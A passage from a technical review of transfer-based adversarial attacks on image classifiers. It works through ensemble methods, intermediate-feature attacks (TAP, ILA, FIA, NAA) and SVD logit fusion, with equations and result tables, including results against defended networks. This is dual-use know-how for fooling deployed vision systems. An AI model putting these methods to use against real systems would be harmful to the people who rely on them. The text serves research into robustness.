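| SVRE | 66.2 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| AdaEA | 67.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
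| CWA | 59.7 | 39.7 | 43.2 |
| SMER | 65.3 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| MBA | 74.1 | 71.0 | 63.0 |

In Wang and colleagues' averages, AdaEA scores 0.3 points above the plain ensemble, mainly because of two of the defences, while SVRE, CWA and SMER score below it. Leaving out the surrogates doesn't change this. These averages don't support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that all four methods outperform plain ensembles.

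MBA clearly performs best. It fine-tunes a surrogate to obtain an approximate distribution over plausible versions of the network, samples several, and maximises their average loss. It doesn't adjust the weights of a fixed set of surrogates, so its advantage seems to come from better and more varied surrogates.

Yang and colleagues' results are more favourable to SVRE. With four fixed surrogates and MI-FGSM, SVRE averaged 79.8%, compared with 72.6% for plain logit fusion and 73.8% for AdaEA. SVRE may help with some sets of surrogates and targets, but drawing four surrogates at random from the pool of 20 helped more (88.4%).

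In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, the plain ensemble fooled three of its four surrogates about 99% of the time but the fourth, VGG-16, only 40.4%, and its success rate never exceeded 1% on a transformer. Averaging probabilities would produce this kind of imbalance. Weak input augmentation may also have contributed, since the benchmark's default back-end has none and Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer depends heavily on augmentation. MBA succeeded on 14.8% to 68.5% of the images, depending on the transformer. AdaEA almost never fooled a transformer, and SVRE did so at most 7.7% of the time.

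## Attacks that disrupt intermediate features

An attack on the logits follows gradients through every layer of the surrogate, including the last few, which may have little in common with the target's. Feature attacks also alter only the input pixels, but they try to change the activations of a middle layer. They leave the last layers out of the loss or use them only to compute fixed weights for those activations.

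Let $h(x)$ be the activations of the chosen layer, flattened into a vector. At each iteration, the attack runs the current image $x'$ through the surrogate up to this layer, computes a loss from $h(x')$, backpropagates it to the pixels and updates the image, usually with I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. The attacks differ mainly in the loss they use.

In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the usual argument for attacking a middle layer. Early layers build basic features and haven't yet separated the classes, so disrupting them does little to the prediction. Late layers process those features in a way specific to one model. Middle layers already carry information about the class but depend less on the particular architecture.

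The attacker also has more freedom in feature space than in pixel space. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that the perturbation budget limits how far each pixel moves but not how far the features move. Two perturbations of 16/255 can look equally faint but change the features by very different amounts.

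### Pushing features away from their clean values

The simplest feature loss is the distance between $h(x')$ and $h(x)$. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added such a distance to the ordinary loss. Their attack, TAP, maximises

$$J(x',y) + \lambda \sum_{d} \big\| T(h_d(x')) - T(h_d(x)) \big\|_2 + \eta \sum_i \big| R_i(x'-x) \big|$$

The second term sums over layers $d$. The function $T$ takes the square root of each activation's magnitude and keeps its sign, so that a few large activations don't dominate. In the third term, $R_i$ is the average of the perturbation over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Perturbations that alternate between neighbouring pixels average to almost zero, so this term favours smooth ones.

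With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, TAP lowered the accuracy of Inception v4 from 97.6% to 22.1%, while I-FGSM lowered it to 67.7% and MI-FGSM to 47.3%. Part of this lead may come from TAP's last step, which extends the change in every pixel value to the full budget, whereas I-FGSM often uses less. But when Zhou and colleagues switched on TAP's two extra terms separately, the feature distance also greatly improved transfer to standard networks. It did little against adversarially trained networks, where the smoothness term helped more.

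With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TAP did no better than I-FGSM (Inception v4's accuracy was 28.1% under TAP and 24.5% under I-FGSM). This may be because $\lambda$ was the same for every surrogate. Zhou and colleagues report that VGG-16's loss gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those of more complex networks, and if the cross-entropy gradient is a thousand times larger, the feature term rarely changes the sign of the sum. They designed the feature term to compensate for vanishing gradients, so it might also have helped less on VGG-16 because its gradients are large, but this is less likely because a small gradient doesn't shorten a sign step.

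*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced NRDM, which drops the cross-entropy and maximises the mean squared change in the features at a single layer of VGG-16. This change and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the attack first transforms the image slightly. NRDM needs no labels, so it can attack any system built on standard image features. Using more layers required a lot of computation and did not notably improve the attack.

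Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, tried to distinguish the features that support the prediction from those that don't. At each position in the image, FDA (the feature disruptive attack) computes the mean activation across channels on the clean image. It treats activations above this mean as support for the current prediction. Let $h_k^{+}$ be these activations at layer $k$ and $h_k^{-}$ the ones below the mean. FDA maximises

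$$\sum_k \Big( \log \big\|h_k^{-}(x')\big\|_2 - \log \big\|h_k^{+}(x')\big\|_2 \Big)$$

over every nonlinearity in the network. The weak activations grow and the strong ones shrink.

"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" argues for attacking features because adversarial examples made by attacking the logits leave much of the original image's information in the deeper layers. Images reconstructed from the features of PGD examples looked very similar to those reconstructed from clean features. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the cosine distance between clean and adversarial features just before the logits of ResNet-152 was 0.49 for PGD and 0.81 for FDA. The gap was much smaller on Inception v3, at 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for FDA.

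The difference matters for systems that reuse the features for another task. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning network initialized from a trained Inception v3, using examples made only on the original Inception v3. PGD lowered the captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, from 103.2 to 48.0. FDA lowered it to 4.9, close to the network's score of 2.8 on pure noise. Because the captioner was built from the surrogate, transfer is easier here than to an unrelated architecture.

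Some evidence suggests that feature changes carry over to the target. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that highly transferable attacks greatly disrupt the target's intermediate features. Zhou and colleagues plotted Inception v4's features for examples made on Inception v3, and TAP's examples lay farther from the clean images than those of FGSM or I-FGSM. This plot is weak evidence because it was made with t-SNE, which doesn't reliably preserve long distances.

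### Enlarging a change that already works

A large feature change is of little use if it goes in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. The intermediate level attack (ILA) of Huang and colleagues takes its direction from an earlier attack:

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as I-FGSM, for ten steps and record the change it causes at the chosen layer. This change is the guide, $g$.
2. For another ten steps, maximise $\big(h(x') - h(x)\big) \cdot g$.

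The dot product is proportional to the projection of the new feature change onto the guide $g$, which is the new change's length times the cosine of its angle to $g$. The attack may therefore make the change point further from $g$ if this lengthens the change enough to increase the projection.

Take a layer with two features and a guide of $(1, 2)$. Suppose that three feature changes are possible within the pixel budget:

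| Feature change | Length | Projection onto the guide |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the guide itself | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| (2, 3) | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| (4, −1) | 4.12 | 0.89 |

A pure distance loss such as NRDM's would select (4, −1), the longest vector, but one nearly perpendicular to the direction that fooled the surrogate. ILA selects (2, 3), which is 7° from the guide and 61% longer than it.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.015 and ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 20 steps of I-FGSM reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy to 45.8%. Ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA reduced it to 27.7%, so the gain doesn't come from extra steps. When MI-FGSM was the first attack, ILA made less difference, lowering accuracy from 35.1% to 30.4%. ILA also strengthened attacks designed to transfer. On ImageNet, with an Inception v3 surrogate and a budget of 0.06, ILA lowered Inception v4's accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3% when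 the guide came from TAP, and from 50.2% to 26.7% when the guide came from I-FGSM with diverse inputs.

A second version of the loss rewards length and direction separately, with a weight that balances them. It lowered target accuracy by about one more point, but the best weight differed between models.

ILA uses only the end point of the first attack. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use every step of it. Their attack, ILA++, records the feature change $h_t - h_0$ and the loss $l_t$ at each step $t$, and then fits a linear function that predicts the loss from the feature change:

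$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_{t} \big(w \cdot (h_t - h_0) - l_t\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The new attack maximises $(h(x') - h_0) \cdot w^*$. Fitting a vector with thousands of entries to about ten data points requires strong regularisation, and in the tests any large $\lambda$ worked about equally well. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, $w^*$ points in the direction of

$$\sum_t l_t \,(h_t - h_0)$$

so the guide is simply a sum of all the feature changes, each weighted by its loss. If only the last step counts, this reduces to ILA. In the two-feature example, suppose that an earlier step changed the features by (1, 0) and had a loss of 1, and that the final change of (1, 2) had a loss of 3. The sum is (4, 6), which has the same direction as (2, 3). In practice, ILA++ first scales each change to length 1, which helped slightly.

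The table gives average untargeted success rates (%) on ten ImageNet CNNs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is close to 8/255.

| Budget | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with ILA | I-FGSM with ILA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 25.3 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| 0.05 | 41.1 | 79.7 | 81.6 |
| 0.1 | 55.3 | 94.9 | 95.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the projection. The linear fit adds 4 points at the smallest budget and almost nothing at the largest, but it takes almost no extra time, since both methods took 2.3 seconds on a GPU to make 100 examples on VGG-19.

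A first attack that transfers better on its own doesn't always make a better guide. At a budget of 0.03, MI-FGSM alone transferred better than I-FGSM (34.9% against 25.3%), but with ILA++ it did worse (57.5% against 60.4%). Ten steps of I-FGSM also gave a better guide than 100 steps, although I-FGSM's own examples transferred better after more steps. Li, Guo and Chen think the early steps overfit the surrogate less. Late steps also resemble each other, so they add little to the fit. Pooling the steps of I-FGSM and PGD raised the average to 62.8%.

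ILA++ produced larger feature changes than ILA with a slightly lower cross-entropy loss on the surrogate, which supports the idea that feature change matters more for transfer than that loss does. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe that with a two-stage design the final feature change inevitably deviates from the guide, like the 7° deviation in the example, and that this can weaken the attack. They propose a single optimisation that seeks a good direction and a large change together.

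### Weighting features by importance

A distance loss treats all features alike and ignores the sign of each change, and both can lead to a worse attack. Suppose a surrogate has two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two features, $h_1 = p_1$ and $h_2 = 3p_2$. The true class's logit is $4h_1 - h_2$, so the first feature supports the class and the second counts against it. The perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most 1.

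| Loss | Pixel change | Feature change | Feature distance | Change in the true class's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted distance | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 3.00 | −3 |
| Unweighted distance, equally good | (0, −1) | (0, −3) | 3.00 | +3 |
| Features weighted by (4, −1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 1.8) | 1.97 | −5 |

The unweighted attack puts its whole budget into the second pixel because the features respond most to that pixel. This attack is as likely to raise the true class's logit as to lower it. The weighted attack changes the features less but lowers the logit more. With a per-pixel budget of 1, the distance loss would be the same for all four combinations of signs, although their effects on the logit range from −7 to +7. TAP avoids this problem partly by keeping the cross-entropy in its loss, and ILA by following a guide.

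The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) of Wang, Guo and colleagues gets its weights from gradients. The gradient of the true class's logit $l_y$ with respect to the features shows how much each one supports the class near the clean image. FIA averages this gradient over altered copies of the image:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and set a random 30% of the pixels in each to zero.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of $l_y$ with respect to the features of the chosen layer.
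3. Add up the gradients and scale the sum to length 1. This gives the weights $w$.
4. Run MI-FGSM for ten steps to minimise $w \cdot h(x')$.

The last step weakens features with positive weights and strengthens those with negative weights. The attack needs the true label. It computes the weights once per image, which takes 30 gradient passes in addition to the ten of the attack itself.

The averaging is essential. By the chain rule, the gradient of $w \cdot h(x')$ with respect to the pixels, taken at the clean image with unaveraged weights, is exactly the gradient of $l_y$. Without averaging, the attack would therefore take the same first step as one that lowers the true class's logit directly, and the two would differ only in later steps, because FIA's weights stay fixed. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that the averaged version beat both an unweighted feature loss and one weighted by the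 raw gradient, by a large margin in every case. They argue that masking leaves the object recognisable, so the gradients tied to the object are consistent across the masked copies while the model-specific ones cancel. Input augmentation at the logits has a similar rationale.

They tested FIA on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The table averages untargeted success rates (in per cent) over the six standard CNNs other than the surrogate. "Augmented" means diverse inputs combined with a method that spreads the perturbation over patches of pixels.

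| Attack | Inception v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.7 | 64.6 | 84.4 |
| NRDM | 43.9 | 70.2 | 74.2 |
| FDA | 32.7 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
| MI-FGSM, augmented | 61.5 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| FIA | 74.0 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| FIA, augmented | 82.4 | 91.9 | 97.2 |

NRDM and FDA do worse than plain MI-FGSM when the surrogate is VGG-16, and FDA also does worse on Inception v3, so disrupting features is evidently not enough by itself. FIA beats NRDM and FDA on every surrogate, but its lead over the augmented logit attack ranges from 12.5 points on Inception v3 to 1.7 on ResNet-152. The comparison may be unfair to FDA, because all the feature attacks used the same single layer, while the original FDA acts on the whole network.

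FIA's best masking rate depends on the target. Wang, Guo and colleagues masked 30% of the pixels for standard targets and 10% for adversarially trained ones. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target has defences can't choose the rate this way, so the published results somewhat overstate how well FIA would work against at least one of the two groups.

### Integrating importance along a path

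A gradient at or near the clean image can understate a feature's importance, an effect called saturation. Suppose a feature $h$ has the value 3 and the class score is $\min(h, 1)$. The gradient is zero because a small change in $h$ does not affect the score, yet removing the feature by setting $h$ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, deal with saturation by following the image along a straight path from black to its full brightness. Let $x_m = \frac{m}{n}x$ be the image at step $m$ of $n$, and let $F$ be the model's output for the true class. The attribution of feature $j$ is the part of the rise in $F$ along the path that passes through that feature:

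$$A_j \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_m) \left( \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_m) \right)$$

The attributions of all the features in a layer add up to the total rise in $F$, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. In the saturation example, if the feature grows evenly from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the feature's total change of 3 gives the correct attribution of 1.

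Computing the inner sum separately for each feature would take nearly a million gradient operations per step of the path. Zhang, Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two factors in the formula are uncorrelated along the path. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

$$A_j \approx \big(h_j(x) - h_j(0)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_m)$$

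This needs only one gradient pass per step of the path. The assumption is questionable, because both factors depend on the brightness of the same image. If the feature in the example grew with the square of the brightness, the average gradient would be 0.58 and the approximate attribution 1.73 instead of 1, so the attributions would no longer add up to the output. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the assumption even helps transfer, because modelling the link between the early and late layers would fit the attack more closely to the surrogate.

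The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) minimises the sum of the attributions with MI-FGSM, using the adversarial image's features in place of $h_j(x)$ and keeping the averaged gradients fixed. The term $h_j(0)$ is then constant, so it does not affect the pixel gradient. Despite the different theory, NAA's loss is therefore nearly the same as FIA's. Both are weighted sums of features, with weights from gradients averaged over 30 altered copies of the image. FIA masks the copies, while NAA darkens them, much as the scale-invariant method does for a loss on the logits.

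Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried to improve on the plain sum by varying the balance between positive and negative attributions, and by applying logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials to emphasise small or large values. Weighting the two equally and leaving the values untransformed worked best. More steps along the path improved transfer, and they chose 30 as a compromise between transfer and computation.

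In their tests, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and four CNNs each used as both surrogate and target, NAA's success rate was 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points higher than FIA's in all twelve transfers between standard networks. The lead was larger on adversarially trained targets, but this seems partly due to a weaker version of FIA. The table gives both papers' success rates (in per cent) with an Inception v3 surrogate. The last two targets were trained on adversarial examples made on several other networks.

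| Target | FIA, in its own paper | FIA, in the NAA paper | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 83.5 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 82.4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 54.5 | 53.3 | 61.5 |
| Inception v3, trained on several networks' examples | 43.9 | 36.1 | 50.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on several networks' examples | 23.5 | 20.0 | 31.5 |

The two papers used different samples of 1,000 images, but their results for MI-FGSM on these targets are within two points of each other. On the fourth target, FIA scored 7.8 points higher in its own paper than in the later tests. Using that higher score would cut NAA's lead from 14.4 points to 6.6. One possible reason for the difference is that the later tests used the masking rate that FIA uses for standard targets.

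The results for FDA vary even more. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, FDA fooled Inception v4 52.3% of the time in the FIA paper and 84.1% in the NAA paper, where it narrowly beat FIA (81.6%). The two papers used different versions of ResNet-152, so the ranking of these attacks can depend on details of the surrogate. A later section compares the attacks under common conditions.

### One fixed direction in feature space

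In FIA and NAA, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is the same weight vector at every step, so the pixel updates vary but always push the features in one direction. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited transfer of feature attacks to this fixed direction. They consider the effect of these attacks essentially equivalent to perturbing the features in one step. P2FA moves the perturbation from pixel space to feature space.

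An attack that follows a fixed direction can miss a feature that starts to matter only partway through. Suppose the true class's logit is $\max(h_1, h_2)$ and the clean features are (3, 2). The gradient is (1, 0), so the attack lowers $h_1$. Once $h_1$ falls below 2, the logit depends only on $h_2$, but an attack with fixed weights keeps lowering $h_1$.

Fixed weights may also improve transfer. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022), a follow-up to ILA++, suggests that ILA++ works partly because it replaces the surrogate's late layers with a linear function, and more linear models tend to produce more transferable adversarial examples. Recomputing the weights at every step reintroduces the late layers. If the weights were also not averaged, FIA would become an ordinary attack on the true class's logit, by the chain-rule argument above. An attack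 that updates its direction therefore needs some other protection against overfitting, such as averaging over altered copies of the input at each step, which would multiply the computation required.

### Which layer to attack

Experiments mostly support the choice of a middle layer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran NAA on six layers of Inception v3 and got the best transfer from two in the middle, although the deepest layers gave the best results on the surrogate itself. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, which describes a targeted attack, measured the features of the best layers and found that they separate the classes well but don't correlate too strongly with the surrogate's output.

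Huang and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation for ILA, with two effects that favour later layers and one that eventually reverses the trend. They made perturbations that fool four networks and used them as an estimate of the best direction for transfer. The feature change caused by I-FGSM, which ILA uses as its guide, was closer to this direction in later layers, so it is a more accurate guide there. When they used the four-network perturbations as the guide instead, ILA improved a great deal in the early layers and very little in the late ones, as expected from this explanation. The four networks included the targets, so a real attacker couldn't use such a guide.

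The second effect is that fewer nonlinear operations remain between a later layer and the output. ILA's projection approximates the decision boundary as flat, which becomes more accurate with depth. In the final layer, the surrogate's boundary is exactly flat, but a boundary shared by many networks probably isn't. Huang and colleagues think this mismatch is why ILA does poorly there. To test this, they added three layers near the end of a ResNet-18, with or without nonlinear activations. ILA's performance fell less in the late layers of the version with activations.

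An attacker also has to find the right layer without access to the target. For FIA, Wang, Guo and colleagues shortlisted a few middle layers and used experimental results to choose the third layer of the third convolutional block in VGG-16 and the end of the second of four blocks in ResNet-152. Huang and colleagues use only the surrogate. They run ILA on each layer in turn and, at every layer, measure the ratio of the feature change it produces to the change from the first attack. They choose the last layer at which this ratio peaks. At a peak, ILA produces a much larger change than the first attack did, so the first attack left room to improve.

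On CIFAR-10, with MI-FGSM as the first attack, this rule found the best layer for all nine transfers from ResNet-18, SENet-18 and DenseNet-121. For GoogLeNet it chose a layer that was too deep and performed up to 1.3 points worse than the best layer. This gap was as large as 7.3 points when C&W was the first attack.

Attacking a poorly chosen layer can still improve transfer. Li, Guo and Chen tried ILA and ILA++ at every convolutional layer of a VGG-19 up to the thirteenth, and even the worst layer gave better transfer than I-FGSM alone. Both attacks worked best at the same layer, so an attacker can choose the layer using ILA, the simpler of the two.

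## Fusing the logits of a feature map's strongest component

FIA and NAA replace the ordinary loss with one computed at a middle layer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss and changes the features instead. The attack reduces a middle layer's features to their strongest component, sends both the full and the reduced features through the rest of the surrogate, and averages the two sets of logits. It doesn't use importance weights, so it avoids the 30 extra gradient passes that FIA and NAA need for each image.

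### The singular value decomposition

For one image, a layer outputs $C$ channels, each a map with $H \times W$ positions. The attack reshapes this output into a matrix $X$ with one row per channel and one column per position. The layer that Weng and colleagues use in Inception v3 has 768 channels and 17 by 17 positions, so $X$ is 768 by 289.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

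$$X = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + s_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The vector $u_i$ has one entry per channel, and $v_i$ has one entry per position. Their outer product is a matrix in which every channel has the same map, $v_i$, scaled by that channel's entry in $u_i$. The vectors $u_i$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the $v_i$. The singular value $s_i$ is therefore the size of the $i$-th component.

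Take a layer with two channels and two positions, where the first channel responds only at the left position:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 6.71 and 2.24. In the first component, both channels have the same flat map, and the second channel is three times as strong as the first. This top-1 component accounts for 90% of the squared size of $X$ (45 of 50), and no other rank-1 matrix is closer to $X$. It describes where activity is high overall and how active each channel is, but not which channel is active where, so it doesn't show that the first channel responded only on the left.

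In Inception v3, the 768 by 289 matrix has 221,952 entries, while its top-1 component needs only 1,058 numbers: 768 channel strengths, 289 map values and one singular value.

### The attack step by step

At each iteration, the attack does the following:

1. Run the current image $x'$ through the surrogate to the chosen layer and reshape the features into $X$.
2. Compute the top-1 component $Z = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$.
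3. Reshape both matrices back into feature maps and pass them separately through the remaining layers. This produces two sets of logits, $l^X$ and $l^Z$.
4. Fuse the logits: $l^F = \beta\, l^X + (1-\beta)\, l^Z$, with $\beta = 0.5$.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss of $l^F$ for the true class, backpropagate it to the pixels and take a step that raises it.

Any back-end can perform the last step, so the method can be added to existing attacks. As with fusion across models, the loss pushes both sets of logits equally hard when their weights are equal. The attack therefore searches for pixel changes that mislead the surrogate both when it uses its full features and when it uses only the top-1 component.

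### Why the strongest component

Weng and colleagues hoped that the top-1 component would contain information that different networks share. One reason comes from domain adaptation, which adapts a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, to another, such as drawings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that the directions with the largest singular values contribute most to generalisation between domains.

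This is only an analogy. Chen and colleagues decomposed the features of a whole batch, with one row per image, so their strongest directions describe how images differ from one another, whereas the attack decomposes the features of a single image. The transfer also differs, because domain adaptation changes the images and a transfer attack changes the network.

The other reason is Eigen-CAM, a method that Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) developed to show which parts of an image a network responds to. It projects the last convolutional layer's features onto their strongest channel direction. In the notation above, this gives

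$$u_1^{\top} X = s_1 v_1^{\top}$$

which is the top-1 component's map. The map usually highlights the main object, without any need for gradients. This is more relevant to the attack, since damaging the object's representation should affect other networks too. But Eigen-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, and the attack turned out to work better at an earlier one.

The same research group later used nearly the opposite argument. The method in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* removes the top-1 component from the features of clean images, then mixes what remains into the features of the adversarial image. The stated reason is that this component is closely tied to the surrogate, so removing it should help transfer.

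With a ResNet-50 surrogate, removing the component gave an average targeted success rate of 80.6% on ten CNNs (including the surrogate), while doubling it gave 77.7%. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, doubling did slightly better than removal on five transformers and one adversarially trained network, at 25.7% compared with 24.8%.

The two methods can both work, because one attacks the top-1 component of the adversarial image's features and the other removes the top-1 component from the clean features it uses as a distraction. Both results could be explained by a component that strongly supports the true class. But the group describes this component both as unusually general and as unusually tied to the surrogate, and those descriptions are hard to reconcile.

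### What fusion does to the features

If the layers after the chosen one were linear, fusing the logits would be the same as weakening every component except the first. Suppose that these layers turn features $X$ into logits $AX + b$. Then

$$l^F = \beta(AX + b) + (1-\beta)(AZ + b) = A\big(Z + \beta(X - Z)\big) + b$$

The matrix $X - Z$ contains all the weaker components. The fused logits are therefore those of a single pass in which the top-1 component keeps its full strength and all the others are scaled by $\beta$. In the two-channel example with $\beta = 0.5$, the features would become

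$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 0.75 \\ 4.25 & 4.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Real layers are nonlinear. For example, suppose a unit computes $\max(0, x - 1.5)$ and its input is the sum of a top-1 component of 0 and a weaker component of 2. The unit outputs 0.5 with the full features and 0 with only the top-1 component, which fusion averages to 0.25. In a single pass with the weaker component halved, the input is 1 and the output is 0.

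This also affects the gradient. In the single pass, the unit is off, so no gradient passes through it to the pixels. With fusion, the unit stays on in the branch with the full features, so the attack can still use its gradient. For any single such unit, fusion gives an output at least as high as the single pass, and the two are equal when both branches are on the same side of the threshold. Later layers may give a unit negative weight, so the difference in the logits can have either sign.

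Weng and colleagues didn't test the single pass with weaker components scaled down, which runs the later layers only once. If it transferred as well as fusion, the benefit would come from emphasising the top-1 component, and fusion would be unnecessary.

### How gradients pass through the decomposition

The top-1 component depends on the image, so backpropagation has to go through the decomposition as well. Let $E$ be a small change in the features, and let $e_{ij} = u_i^{\top} E v_j$ be its part along the $i$-th channel direction and the $j$-th position direction. To first order, the top-1 component then changes by

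$$e_{11}\, u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{s_1}{s_1^2 - s_j^2}\Big[ (s_1 e_{j1} + s_j e_{1j})\, u_j v_1^{\top} + (s_1 e_{1j} + s_j e_{j1})\, u_1 v_j^{\top} \Big]$$

Every term contains an $e$ with at least one index equal to 1, so a feature change made up only of weaker directions has no first-order effect on $Z$, and the second branch sends no gradient along it. In the Inception v3 layer, the second branch can send gradient along only $768 + 289 - 1 = 1{,}056$ of the 221,952 directions, or about 0.5%.

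An attack has to change many activations together to change the top-1 component much. If the component is spread evenly over all channels and positions and is much larger than the rest, changing a single activation by 1 changes $Z$ by a total length of only 0.07. Isolated changes therefore have little effect on the second branch, which may be one reason the attack overfits the surrogate less. Weng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

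When the two largest singular values are close, the denominator is small and the multipliers in the sum are large. If $s_2$ is half of $s_1$, the two multipliers are 1.33 and 0.67. If $s_2$ is 90% of $s_1$, they are 5.3 and 4.7, so a small change in the features can change the top-1 component's direction substantially.

An implementation could avoid this instability by treating $u_1$ and $v_1$ as constants during backpropagation, but then only one direction would receive gradient from the second branch. If only $u_1$ were constant, 289 directions would receive it. Weng and colleagues write that the attack updates the image by backpropagation, but they don't specify which derivative they use. The code for *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* uses PyTorch, which can differentiate the SVD automatically, so a direct implementation would use the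 full derivative.

### Results on standard networks

Weng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images in ImageNet format, with a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations. The surrogates were Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The targets were these four networks plus ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

With MI-FGSM and Inception v3 as the surrogate, fusing the logits raises the published average success rate from 54.5% to 58.2%. That average includes the surrogate itself, which the attack fools every time with or without fusion. Over the other five networks, the average rises from 45.4% to 49.9%, a gain of 4.5 points instead of 3.7.

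The table gives the average for each back-end, excluding the surrogate, in per cent without and with the fused logits. DI-FGSM uses diverse inputs (DIM). SI-NI-FGSM combines the scale-invariant method (SIM), which uses five copies of the image, with a look-ahead form of momentum. S²I-FGSM randomly changes the frequency spectrum of 20 copies of the image, and VT-MI-FGSM corrects each gradient using 20 nearby points.

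| Back-end | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45.4 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 50.7 | 50.8 → 59.1 | 64.4 → 69.0 |
| DI-FGSM | 38.2 → 42.5 | 36.3 → 40.3 | 44.2 → 50.1 | 64.6 → 68.7 |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 72.2 → 75.7 | 77.9 → 79.9 | 80.9 → 85.6 | 82.2 → 84.5 |
| S²I-FGSM | 55.9 → 63.4 | 56.4 → 61.7 | 64.4 → 68.5 | 75.0 → 77.9 |
| VT-MI-FGSM | 67.3 → 74.5 | 68.9 → 74.3 | 72.6 → 81.5 | 79.0 → 83.8 |

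The gains range from 2.0 to 8.9 points. Each average covers five targets, and success rose in all 100 of the underlying comparisons. These comparisons share images and networks, so they aren't independent, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be noise.

Fusion also helps against a different family of CNN. Across the five back-ends, attacks made on Inception v3 gained an average of 5.9 points against the two related Inception networks and 5.1 points against the three ResNets.

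Fusion doesn't make the images visibly more distorted either. Weng and colleagues measured SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, between the clean and adversarial images made on Inception v3. For MI-FGSM, SSIM was 0.834 without fusion and 0.833 with it. For VT-MI-FGSM, fusion raised SSIM from 0.839 to 0.862 and also improved transfer. This makes it less likely that fusion helps just by using more of the allowed perturbation.

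### Results on defended networks

Weng and colleagues also attacked ten defences. Four were networks trained on adversarial examples, and the other six included JPEG compression, random resizing, and systems such as NRP that are designed to remove the perturbation. For these tests they used five stronger back-ends, most of which combine several kinds of augmentation.

Fusion raised the average success rate for every surrogate and back-end, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the strongest back-end improved from 74.1% to 77.5%. Fusion had the higher success rate in 196 of the 200 comparisons on single defences. Three of the four exceptions involved NRP.

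The largest gains again came from Inception-ResNet v2, where one back-end went from 58.8% to 68.0%. The corresponding gain on Inception v4 was 3.3 points. Weng and colleagues don't explain why the surrogates differ so much. They chose a different layer for each network, so the difference could come from the choice of layer or from the network itself.

### Layer, weight and number of components

A middle-to-late layer worked best on both surrogates used to compare layers. This was the last block with a 17 by 17 feature map in Inception v3 and the third of four stages in ResNet-152. Weng and colleagues argue that earlier layers contain too little information about the object. They suggest that the last layer gives weaker results because its features generalise less well and because its top-1 component is already close to the full features, so the second branch adds little.

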